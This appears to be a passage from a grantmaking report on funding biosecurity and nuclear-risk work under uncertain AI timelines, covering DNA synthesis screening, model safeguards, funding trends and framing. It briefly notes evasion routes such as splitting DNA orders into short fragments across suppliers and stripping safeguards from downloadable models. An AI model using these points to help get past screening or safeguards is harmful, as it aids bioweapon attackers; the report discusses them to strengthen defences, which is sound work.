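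An attacker who can tell which suppliers don't screen will succeed every time. IFP therefore opposes publishing a list of suppliers that do screen, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months after its own deadline. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), anyone with federal funding for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screener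 hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main gap is that laboratories and companies without federal money can still buy from anyone, and a future administration can change the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further. The House bill dates from 31 August and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January. Binding rules would follow within a year, so a grant supporting that effort might start to reduce risk in about two years.

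Scientists interviewed about the policy pointed out other weaknesses (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but noted that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop machines already in use and about ways to alter a pathogen without synthetic DNA. The agency that must write the standards also has no guaranteed funding to do so.

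American law can reach only part of the market. Of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, IFP places 25% in the United States, 11% in the European Union and 33% in China. Even if every American and European supplier screened, only 36% of suppliers would be covered unless others screened voluntarily, as some already do. Coverage can't get close to the target unless Chinese suppliers screen too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. For example, IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American grants.

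Screening also shows why lead time should run from the date of the grant. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that chemists first built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and that companies had screening software by the middle of that decade. A binding American rule will have taken 25 years if the count starts in 2002. A board that used that figure would reject the project just as it was about to produce results.

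It is much less clear how long screening will keep working. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report that better ways to join short fragments have made gene-length checks insufficient on their own, and that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They are optimistic about the fixes, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became too weak. They write for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening for years and has good reason to defend it, so their criticism is more informative than similar criticism from an opponent. The staff could reasonably assume that screening will stay effective for only five to ten years unless someone keeps paying for upgrades.

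### Model safeguards, vaccines and new staff

Safeguards on AI models take effect very quickly. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or offer some abilities only to approved scientists. Axios reported in August that Anthropic does not make protein design and other research biology abilities generally available in its most capable model. But a safeguard protects people only while attackers can't get the same help from another model, such as one they can download and strip of its protections. If such models catch up in a year, the safeguard provides one year of protection whether the window is five years or fifteen, and the company has to do the work again for the next model.

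A vaccine platform is a reusable method for making vaccines. With messenger RNA (mRNA), for example, manufacturers change the genetic instructions for each disease and keep most of the process. IFP says companies delivered mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in less than nine months, thanks to decades of earlier investment. Poor countries then waited more than two years for enough doses. AI is more likely to make a grant for basic research redundant than one for factories and distribution.

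Vaccines for a single germ can also cost far more than making the germ. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001. A researcher later recreated horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. That is a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favour, and the attacker could switch to another germ.

Field-building means finding and training people for a field. People with short timelines often cut it first because its results come slowly. Cutting it makes sense for a scholarship that puts a 20-year-old through a doctorate, but less sense for hiring an experienced manager, who could be useful in six months. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) includes field-building among the layers of defence because the teams to build the other layers mostly don't exist yet. IFP counted fewer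 than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines, although the 2030 targets depend on that work.

### Three kinds of nuclear project

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent check of whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them could lead to a launch by accident, by mistake or without permission. Reviewers trace how a false signal, a broken part or a disloyal officer could cause a disaster, ask what would stop it, and recommend changes. The United States carried out a review in the early 1990s that took about two years. By 1997, the navy had fitted its missile submarines with a coded lock the reviewers recommended.

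AI makes such reviews more valuable because it adds new ways for things to go wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that AI affects many nuclear systems at once, whereas reviewers could inspect older technology one device at a time. AI also makes each review go out of date sooner, because an army might update its intelligence software every month, while a lock can stay the same for decades. A review method that governments can reuse would therefore stay useful longer than a single report, which makes it the better use of a grant in this respect.

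Hotlines are quick and cheap to set up. Washington and Moscow had one running ten months after the Cuban missile crisis and ten weeks after signing the agreement to build it. Their main weakness is that the other side may not answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. A project to persuade the American and Chinese armed forces to answer in a crisis may do more good than another telephone line.

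Arms reductions that depend on a treaty are slow. Negotiations for the first START treaty began in 1982, and the two sides finished the cuts in 2001. New START was faster, but its limits still took effect nine years after talks began. Leaders can also act alone. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts to short-range nuclear weapons, and American bombers came off alert the next day. The collapse of the Soviet Union gave him an unusual opportunity that nobody can schedule, but experts could prepare a unilateral step in a year or two and have it ready in case another comes. In the estimates, this is a project with a short lead time and a low chance of success, unlike a treaty that takes 19 years. A unilateral step is also easier to reverse than a treaty.

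### Why AI can make a defence more valuable

Controls on the materials for a biological weapon stop more attacks once AI supplies the knowledge, because getting the materials is then the main obstacle. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in the number of people who could design a weapon made those controls ten times as valuable. Snyder-Beattie gives this as a reason to fund DNA screening, since even perfect instructions are useless without the materials.

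The argument assumes that AI doesn't help people get the materials, but it might, for instance by planning how to split an order among several suppliers. Suppose AI makes ten times as many people able to design an attack, but cuts the share that screening stops from a half to a tenth. Screening is then still twice as valuable as before. At a twentieth, the two effects cancel out, and below that AI has made screening less valuable. The staff should therefore ask grantees how well their controls work against attackers who use AI, as well as how many such attackers there might be.

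A barrier at one bottleneck can also push attackers towards another. Someone who obtains a live pathogen doesn't need to order its genome, and someone who hires a contract laboratory may not need much skill. Monrad and colleagues are therefore starting a second programme, which covers live pathogens, automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) organises possible safeguards by the attack step each would interrupt. A foundation could sort its grants the same way to see which steps they don't cover.

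AI can also make a defence more valuable by making it cheaper. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can help defenders as to how it threatens biosecurity. For example, in a study cited by IFP, AI assistance cut the cost of checking a DNA customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as human reviewers. A supplier with 10,000 new customers a year would save almost $130,000, which removes much of the reason small companies give for not checking.

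AI lowers the value of some other projects. Keeping basic laboratory knowledge away from novices achieves less if a chatbot can teach it. Lists of known dangerous sequences also become less useful if new organisms are easy to design, as CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns. AI barely changes the value of training staff who handle known viruses.

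### Common mistakes

An easy mistake is to add AI to a project's title without changing its design. Suppose a wastewater programme changes its name to "AI-ready pathogen surveillance" but buys the same machines and samples the same cities. It should get the same score as before, because its value hasn't changed. A real redesign might add airports, in case an attack begins in ten cities at once, or software that looks for signs of genetic engineering. The staff can ask every applicant which purchases, hires or dates would be different if AI made no difference to the risk. If none would, the description can mention AI, but the score shouldn't reflect it.

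Some plans contain both kinds of change. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to the 15 technologies in its long-term programme (*An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, 2026). The Commission wants money for tests and safeguards for AI models, which is new work. It also wants AI-enabled disease surveillance, but the programme already included surveillance, so a funder would need to find out what the AI adds.

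Another mistake is to treat a target date as a forecast. People who set targets are usually trying to recruit staff or raise money, and governments miss even their own legal deadlines. If the new screening policy slipped by another 15 months, it would take full effect in January 2029, so a five-year window would include about three years of protection instead of four.

Some people make the opposite mistake and fund only fast projects. A grant that produces a report in six months seems to have a short lead time, but the report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. If a ministry takes four years to adopt the report's recommendations, the lead time is four and a half years, and the staff should use that figure when comparing the grant with a mask stockpile.

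## Dividing money and staff when timelines are uncertain

Sometimes it is better to plan for a less likely arrival date for transformative AI than for the most likely one. Suppose a trustee thinks there is a 60% chance that it arrives in five years and a 40% chance that it arrives in 15. A grant for better missile inspections would reduce risk by 0.05 percentage points in the five-year case and 0.3 in the 15-year case. Weighted by probability, those reductions are 0.03 and 0.12 points, so four-fifths of the grant's expected value comes from the case the trustee thinks is less likely.

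Arguments about timelines are usually about how likely each timeline is. How much difference one can make under each timeline matters just as much but has received far less attention.

### Where effort does most good

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, calls this second factor leverage. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

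People who focus on the earliest date usually argue that fewer others will have had time to help, and that an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives suddenly. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points. But a later date gives people who work on AI risk more time to learn and gather resources. If those resources grew by 10–25% a year, as the effective altruism community has historically, they would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. The field would also be more crowded by then, though, and safety researchers might have lost their close ties to the leading AI companies.

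Preventing a takeover may also be worth more on some dates than on others, because it achieves little if a dictator or a world war then ruins the future. MacAskill and Taylor each guessed how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Taylor's guesses were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, while MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. On these figures, someone should aim at 2027 instead of 2035 only if doing so would cut takeover risk by at least 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill).

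They think experienced people who can start work immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new organisations need time to hire and to spend money well, so funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. Work that improves the future in other ways does best when planned for even later dates. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the ranking, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

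Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons on both sides. All of them are about AI safety, and only some apply to pandemics and nuclear war.

| Delaney's reason | Favours | Does it apply to pandemics and nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people will have had time to help | Earlier dates | Partly, for AI-assisted attacks |
| The near future is easier to predict | Earlier dates | Weakly, since a respirator works the same way in any decade |
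| Most of the danger may lie in early arrival | Earlier dates | No, because a longer window contains more outbreaks and crises |
| Switching to a later date is easier than switching to an earlier one | Earlier dates | For masks, yes, but not for a treaty team that has disbanded |
| Junior people will gain influence | Later dates | Yes |
| Some work has to happen in sequence | Later dates | Yes, especially for treaties |
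| A future government may listen more | Later dates | It varies, since this White House tightened DNA rules but let New START lapse |
| If early arrival means near-certain doom, only later dates offer much hope | Later dates | Hardly |
| The best futures may need more preparation | Later dates | Yes, for donors who care most about the far future |

Delaney finds the case for earlier dates a bit stronger and suggests planning for "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. Under this rule, the foundation's trustee who gives a 25% chance to a five-year window and another 25% to a 15-year window would plan for 15 years. The other trustee, who gives 75% to five years, would plan for five.

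For ordinary pandemic and nuclear risks, 30% is probably too early. MacAskill and Taylor also guessed the chance that war, bioweapons or a similar catastrophe will ruin the future over the next century, assuming no AI takeover or extreme concentration of power. Taylor's estimates are 3% if AI research is automated by 2027 and 5% if it is automated by 2045, while MacAskill's are 1.5% and 4.5%. They call some of the note's numbers "illegible guesses", but the higher risk with later automation agrees with the earlier arithmetic on windows.

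A donor who cares mainly about the far future has another reason to give more weight to scenarios where transformative AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor think an AI takeover is less likely in those scenarios, so a pandemic grant would keep more of its long-run value.

Since defences against AI-assisted attacks are needed sooner, the staff should plan different grants for different dates.

### What organisations have decided

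In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced the clearest shift towards AI. Its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons: AGI by 2030 is plausible, laws and norms for it are not yet fixed, and the charity has a chance to help more people influence them. The charity planned "little to no investigation" of careers in other fields, and suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

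In *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*, 80,000 Hours said that about 80% of its podcast episodes would be about AI, up from about 40% in the previous two years. The charity would stop writing new articles on other subjects but keep its old ones online. It would also accept fewer people for advice if their main interest was not AI.

Biosecurity fared better than nuclear risk in the change at 80,000 Hours. The charity now judges work by how much it helps AI go well, rather than by how closely it relates to AI, so it can still cover AI-assisted pandemics. Its May 2026 strategy names AI-enabled biological risks among its main concerns, alongside misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power, but doesn't name nuclear war (80,000 Hours, 2026).

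Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also become more worried about short timelines, but spends more on both fields. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports these commitments:

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
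| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Last year Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. In an April 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving said the work was urgent partly because AI could help attackers. It also listed mirror bacteria, which could be catastrophic without any AI involvement.

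Nuclear funders have added AI to their programmes without reorganising around it. In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, launched a consortium with several other donors. The consortium has a budget of $10.2 million over two years, and each donor keeps control of its own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that AI and space are two of the consortium's special interests.

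Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects, mostly about older problems, and none has AI in its title. Three are about nuclear weapons or escalation in space. Others cover crisis channels, China's arsenal and what to do after deterrence fails.

The main new programme on AI is a course for nuclear specialists. It receives $400,000, about 5% of the total, in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology runs it for 25–30 mid-career professionals a year, with training in Silicon Valley and a research project under expert mentors. According to Carnegie's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms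 control.

The grant works out at $6,700–8,000 per person over two years. That is cheap enough to make it a good model for a foundation that wants AI knowledge in its nuclear programme without relying on a particular AI timeline. It is too early to tell whether the grant changes anyone's work. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes the first group's week in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Has money for other risks collapsed?

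Coefficient Giving's figures show a fivefold rise in biosecurity funding over two years, although one commenter on Clatterbuck's article had the impression that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. In both 2024 and 2025, the grantmaker committed roughly 18 cents to biosecurity for each dollar it committed to AI. These figures are evidence against Clatterbuck's suggestion that AI, pandemics and nuclear war compete for one fixed budget. Concern about AI seems to have brought new money into biosecurity. The figures leave out any biosecurity spending by AI companies and their foundations. The staff should find out how much that is before they try to fill a gap.

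The commenter was right about nuclear funding, at least for a few years. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, a fall of two-thirds. But 2018 was a peak, and the fall from 2016's $45.9 million was 41%.

Estimates of philanthropic funding for nuclear security differ. An index cited by Longview Philanthropy recorded only $51.9 million for 2018. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives an average of about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation.

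MacArthur then left the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* describes 52 final grants totalling $30 million, after roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020. Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview planned to give $10 million, but she still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She has spent much of her career among nuclear funders and wanted there to be more of them. MacArthur's evaluation is more positive. It found that many core organisations had made progress in securing new money, though MacArthur also had a reason to see its exit favourably.

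Nuclear security funding declined for reasons other than AI. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes MacArthur's programme as one of several time-limited "big bets". Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* traces the decline back much further, reporting that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984 but only 25 did by 1994.

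Comparable totals for recent years are hard to find, but Carnegie, at least, has not cut back. It awarded $8.2 million in January 2026, after the grants announced in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Its average since 1983 is about $4 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. Promising projects still need far more money than is available. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications, including more than $68 million of promising proposals, and that it awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the amount those proposals sought.

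The foundation's $10 million a year for biosecurity is less than 7% of what Coefficient Giving alone has committed in 2026. The same sum for nuclear work would be more than a fifth of the field's average funding in Toma's figures. If the foundation moved all its nuclear money into AI, it would leave a funding gap two-thirds the size of the one MacArthur left, and the field has few donors to fill it.

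### Splitting $10 million

Suppose $10 million of the foundation's grants, drawn from both fields, come up for renewal. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid with projects as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of impact in each cell. The staff could fill one in and then sort the projects into three groups:

- **Work that pays under any timeline.** Respirators, DNA screening, checks on AI-assisted intelligence, and a core team of arms control experts, since talks could begin in any year.
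- **Work that pays only under short timelines.** Talks about submarine tracking, exercises on a crisis over data centres, and safety plans for fully automated laboratories.
- **Work that pays only under long timelines.** Doctoral scholarships, inspection methods for a treaty ten years away, and better ventilation in ordinary buildings.

If, as before, each doubling of a group's spending brings the same benefit as the previous doubling, the last dollar does equal good in every group when each gets money in proportion to its weight. A group's weight is the chance that its work proves useful, multiplied by the benefit of a doubling if it does.

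The starting assumptions are that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years and that a doubling does equal good in each group when the work is useful. These give weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which produce the first row of the table. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Belief | Any timeline | Only short | Only long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of transformative AI within ten years | $5.0m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
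| 25% chance | $5.0m | $1.25m | $3.75m |
| 75% chance | $5.0m | $3.75m | $1.25m |
| Short-only work does three times as much good when it pays | $3.3m | $5.0m | $1.7m |
| Long-only work is half as likely to succeed | $5.7m | $2.9m | $1.4m |
| Another donor puts $3 million into short-only work | $6.5m | $0.25m | $3.25m |

The two trustees, at 25% and 75%, disagree about where to put $2.5 million of the $10 million. They could approve the other $7.5 million immediately and spend the rest of the meeting on the disputed part.

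Other beliefs can matter as much as timeline estimates. Someone who thinks the last years before transformative AI will be extremely dangerous might assign three times as much value to short-only work. That would double its share, a bigger change than raising the chance of early arrival from 50% to 75%. Calling another donor could matter nearly as much, because $3 million from elsewhere would almost remove the case for the foundation's own short-only grants.

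If returns hardly fell as spending grew, the whole $10 million would go, under the starting weights, to work that is useful under any timeline. The example also depends on sorting grants honestly. A grant for safeguards against today's chatbots belongs in the group that is useful under any timeline, even if the proposal repeatedly mentions 2030.

Staff are harder to divide than money, because a person can't easily spend a quarter of their time on a subject they don't know. In a team of eight, two people might work full-time on projects that are useful only if timelines are short, much as Coefficient Giving has a separate team for short timelines. Delaney thinks people should specialise even when they agree about timelines. An officer who already knows people in early warning could take the urgent work, and a new graduate could learn about verification.

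Small, urgent grants can take as many hours as large ones, so staff time may run out before money does. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main limit. It also thinks money received now is worth more to its grantees than money in two years, since they need time to hire and plan. That weakens the case for saving the foundation's money until timelines are clearer. The history of nuclear funding weakens it too, because MacAskill and Taylor's argument about growing resources depends on the community growing, and the nuclear field has shrunk.

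### When to change the split

80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would look for signs that its new strategy was going wrong, but it named no thresholds in that statement. A reader called untanglerfish proposed that the charity commit to returning to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030.

The foundation could write rules like these before its next grants go out:

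| Check | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | The longest 50% time horizon METR has measured is under 85 hours | Move $1.25 million from short-only to long-only work |
| December 2027 | At least a quarter of AI users finish the core tasks in a repeat uplift trial, and few others do | Move $1 million to model safeguards and controls on materials |
| Within three months of the news, until 2030 | A nuclear-armed government admits that AI interprets data in its early-warning system | Move $500,000 to fail-safe reviews and exercises with officers |
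| December 2028 | China, Russia and the United States have held no formal arms control talks | Move $500,000 from treaty research to steps that one government can take alone |

The 85 hours in the first rule would mean that progress since November 2026 had been about half as fast as METR's trend. If the staff think such a slowdown is three times as likely if transformative AI is more than ten years away as if it is closer, a 50% chance of arrival within ten years falls to 25%. Under the table above, short-only work then gets $1.25 million instead of $2.5 million.

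Rules of this kind can fail because the evidence never arrives. The trial might never happen, and a government that puts AI into its warning system has strong reasons to keep that secret. The lack of evidence would then look like good news. The foundation could help pay for the trial and accept weaker evidence from governments, such as procurement notices or testimony to a parliament.

The evidence can also mislead. Under a rule based on how well OpenAI's o3 did at virology troubleshooting, funders would have moved money in April 2025, but Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices. That trial was too small to rule out a real effect, though, so a null result from a similar trial shouldn't trigger large cuts. METR has already had to move to harder tasks, so its measure may change again.

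A date alone can be a bad basis for deciding when to stop funding a field. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave nuclear funding, and it made its last nuclear grants in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. According to its own evaluation, the programme ended at "a sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were heightened. The foundation could require a new vote before any planned exit takes effect.

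The board could ask an outsider to judge whether the rule's conditions have been met, because staff whose jobs depend on a programme may find reasons to dismiss the evidence. It could also limit how much money moves in a year, say to $1.5 million of the $10 million, because forecasts change quickly. Cuts to expert teams, which are hard to rebuild, should need stronger evidence than cuts to equipment purchases.

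## Describing the work to officials, funders and the public

The foundation doesn't have to describe a grant using the reason that persuaded the board to make it. Staff could accurately describe a stockpile of respirators as pandemic preparedness, defence against terrorism or protection from AI misuse. The table gives a rough judgement of the benefits and risks of each description.

| Audience | Pandemic preparedness | Defence against terrorism | Protection from AI misuse |
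|---|---|---|---|
| Health officials | Fits their job, but competes with hospitals for money | Opens up security budgets, but may bring secrecy | Explains why old stockpiles may be too small, but can seem remote |
| Military planners | Looks like another department's job | Fits their plans, though they may reserve the masks for troops | Gets their interest, but the money may go to AI systems instead |
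| Legislators | Helps every constituency, but interest fades between outbreaks, and masks became partisan during COVID-19 | Appeals to both parties, but favours catching attackers over protecting people | Topical, but draws masks into fights over AI regulation |
| AI companies | Gives them little reason to pay | Gives them some reason, if their models could help an attacker | Gives them a clear reason, but they may treat a donation as a substitute for safeguards |
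| The public | Familiar, though many people are tired of it | Memorable, but frightening | New, but may sound like science fiction |

Some security specialists now describe preparedness as deterrence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) counts detection, emergency response and recovery as deterrence, and Axios noted that RAND's August report treats public health in much the same way. This is deterrence by denial, aimed at human attackers, and it gives a defence ministry a familiar reason to pay for masks. But a ministry that bought masks only as a deterrent might neglect natural outbreaks such as bird flu, which cannot be deterred.

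Nuclear grants involve the same choice. A project on how officers check automated warnings could be called nuclear safety, military reliability or AI safety. "Military reliability" probably sounds least like criticism to the armed forces. A description for both AI developers and nuclear policymakers should avoid both groups' jargon.

### When only the description changes

The closest large experiment, reported in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026), is about climate policy. In it, 12,325 people in six European countries rated the same three energy proposals. Some, chosen at random, first read an introduction about floods and droughts, and the rest read one about energy shortages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Average support was 4.76 out of 7 with the climate introduction and 4.79 with the energy one. With more than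 5,600 people in each group, a true difference of more than a tenth of a point is unlikely.

The averages hid opposite reactions. Compared with the energy introduction, the climate introduction raised support among people who ranked climate change as the crisis that had most changed how they saw their future. It lowered support among those who put the economy or immigration first. Lindahl and colleagues conclude that framing changes who supports a policy more than how many people do. They write the average effect as a weighted sum:

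average effect = s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + …

Here s is each group's share of the audience and δ is how much the description changes that group's support. Suppose describing the work in terms of AI raises support by 0.7 points among people who worry most about AI and lowers it by 0.3 points among everyone else. In a legislature where 30% worry most about AI, the effects cancel out: (0.3 × 0.7) − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0. Among technology donors, 90% of whom might worry most about AI, the same description raises average support by 0.6 points.

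So the staff should choose a description for each audience and not expect much from a new slogan aimed at everyone. The experiment has limits, though. The climate introduction also mentioned food prices and the other one mentioned energy prices, so the two differed in more than the label. Respondents also gave up nothing by expressing support.

Two studies of messages about AI itself suggest that people respond little to distant or extreme dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, but that concern rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that showing some officials a prompt about AI's long-term effects made no statistically significant difference to whether they expected AI to be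 good or bad for the country by 2100.

No published experiment seems to compare AI and non-AI descriptions of the same biosecurity or nuclear project. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. If answers varied as much as in Lindahl and colleagues' study, a sample of about 1,650 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. The results would be weak evidence of how generals or ministers would respond, so the staff would still have to try drafts on a few of them.

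### Whether one worry crowds out another

Some people in the nuclear and pandemic fields fear that talk of AI will draw concern away from their own subjects. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can worry only so much, so a new threat displaces old ones. COVID-19 allowed researchers to test whether a new threat reduces worry about climate change.

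Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. In the United States, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that people shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as COVID-19 spread.

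Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in data from the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 grew, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that attention may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, found worries rising together in a wartime survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. Anxious people may simply have given higher answers to both questions.

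For the foundation, how much attention people give a risk may matter more than how much they worry about it. A minister can fear nuclear war as much as ever and still have time for only one meeting a month on unlikely disasters. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite a European experiment in which about 28% of people supported fuel taxes without any prompt, and about 40% did after a reminder of climate change. When the reminder also mentioned another crisis, either COVID-19 or Russian aggression, support was roughly 30%.

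A proposal that opens with AI, terrorism and influenza together might lose support in the same way. The effect may be weaker for respirators because they protect against all three, whereas fuel taxes do nothing about a virus or an invasion. Still, it is probably safer to lead with one threat and mention the others later.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test involving AI. Critics often say that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

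The existential headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

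These findings make it less likely that a message about AI would stop people caring about other dangers, but they don't settle the question for pandemics or nuclear war, because Hoes and Gilardi compared two kinds of AI harm and their participants had no budget to divide. The staff could learn more by comparing how many meetings and how much money officials give to arms control before and after AI becomes a priority.

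### What the AI description won in Washington

When advocates tie an old biosecurity request to AI, changes in AI policy can affect it, as happened with checks on synthetic DNA orders. President Biden's executive order on AI required a screening framework for federally funded research, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Suppliers had to attest that they checked orders and customers. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which left the framework without its original backing.

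The new administration wanted the United States to dominate AI, and biosecurity groups adapted their arguments to that goal. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the government to keep the framework as part of a plan to "strengthen America's AI leadership", and warned that a disaster could make the public lose trust in AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) put screening first in its recommendations and linked safeguards to American industry's competitiveness.

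The White House included their request in the "Invest in Biosecurity" section of *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The plan also called for enforcement, going further than asking suppliers to attest that they complied.

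It is hard to know how much the AI description contributed to this. In May 2025, two months before the plan, Trump signed a separate order on dangerous biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The 15-month delay before the new screening policy is measured from that order's deadline, not from anything in the AI plan. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) praised the May order for requiring legislative proposals within 180 days. Hopkins attributes screening's political momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents.

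Screening would therefore probably have survived without the AI plan, but the plan gave it a second set of supporters and more follow-up. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) called Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, to a hearing on how the government was carrying out the plan.

The government has since delivered part of what the plan promised by issuing the November 2026 screening policy. The standards agency NIST is responsible for issuing screening standards and tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. NTI points out that rules for buyers without federal money still depend on Congress.

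Concern about AI may also be reviving support for biosecurity work where other arguments did not. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving this work amid fears of AI-enabled attacks, years after cutting the departments responsible. But the plan's biosecurity section had nothing on masks or clean air. Describing a project in terms of AI seems to work best when officials can easily connect the project to AI. It also makes the project vulnerable when a new president discards the last one's AI policy. Screening survived that change partly because it had other justifications.

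### Whether to mention dates

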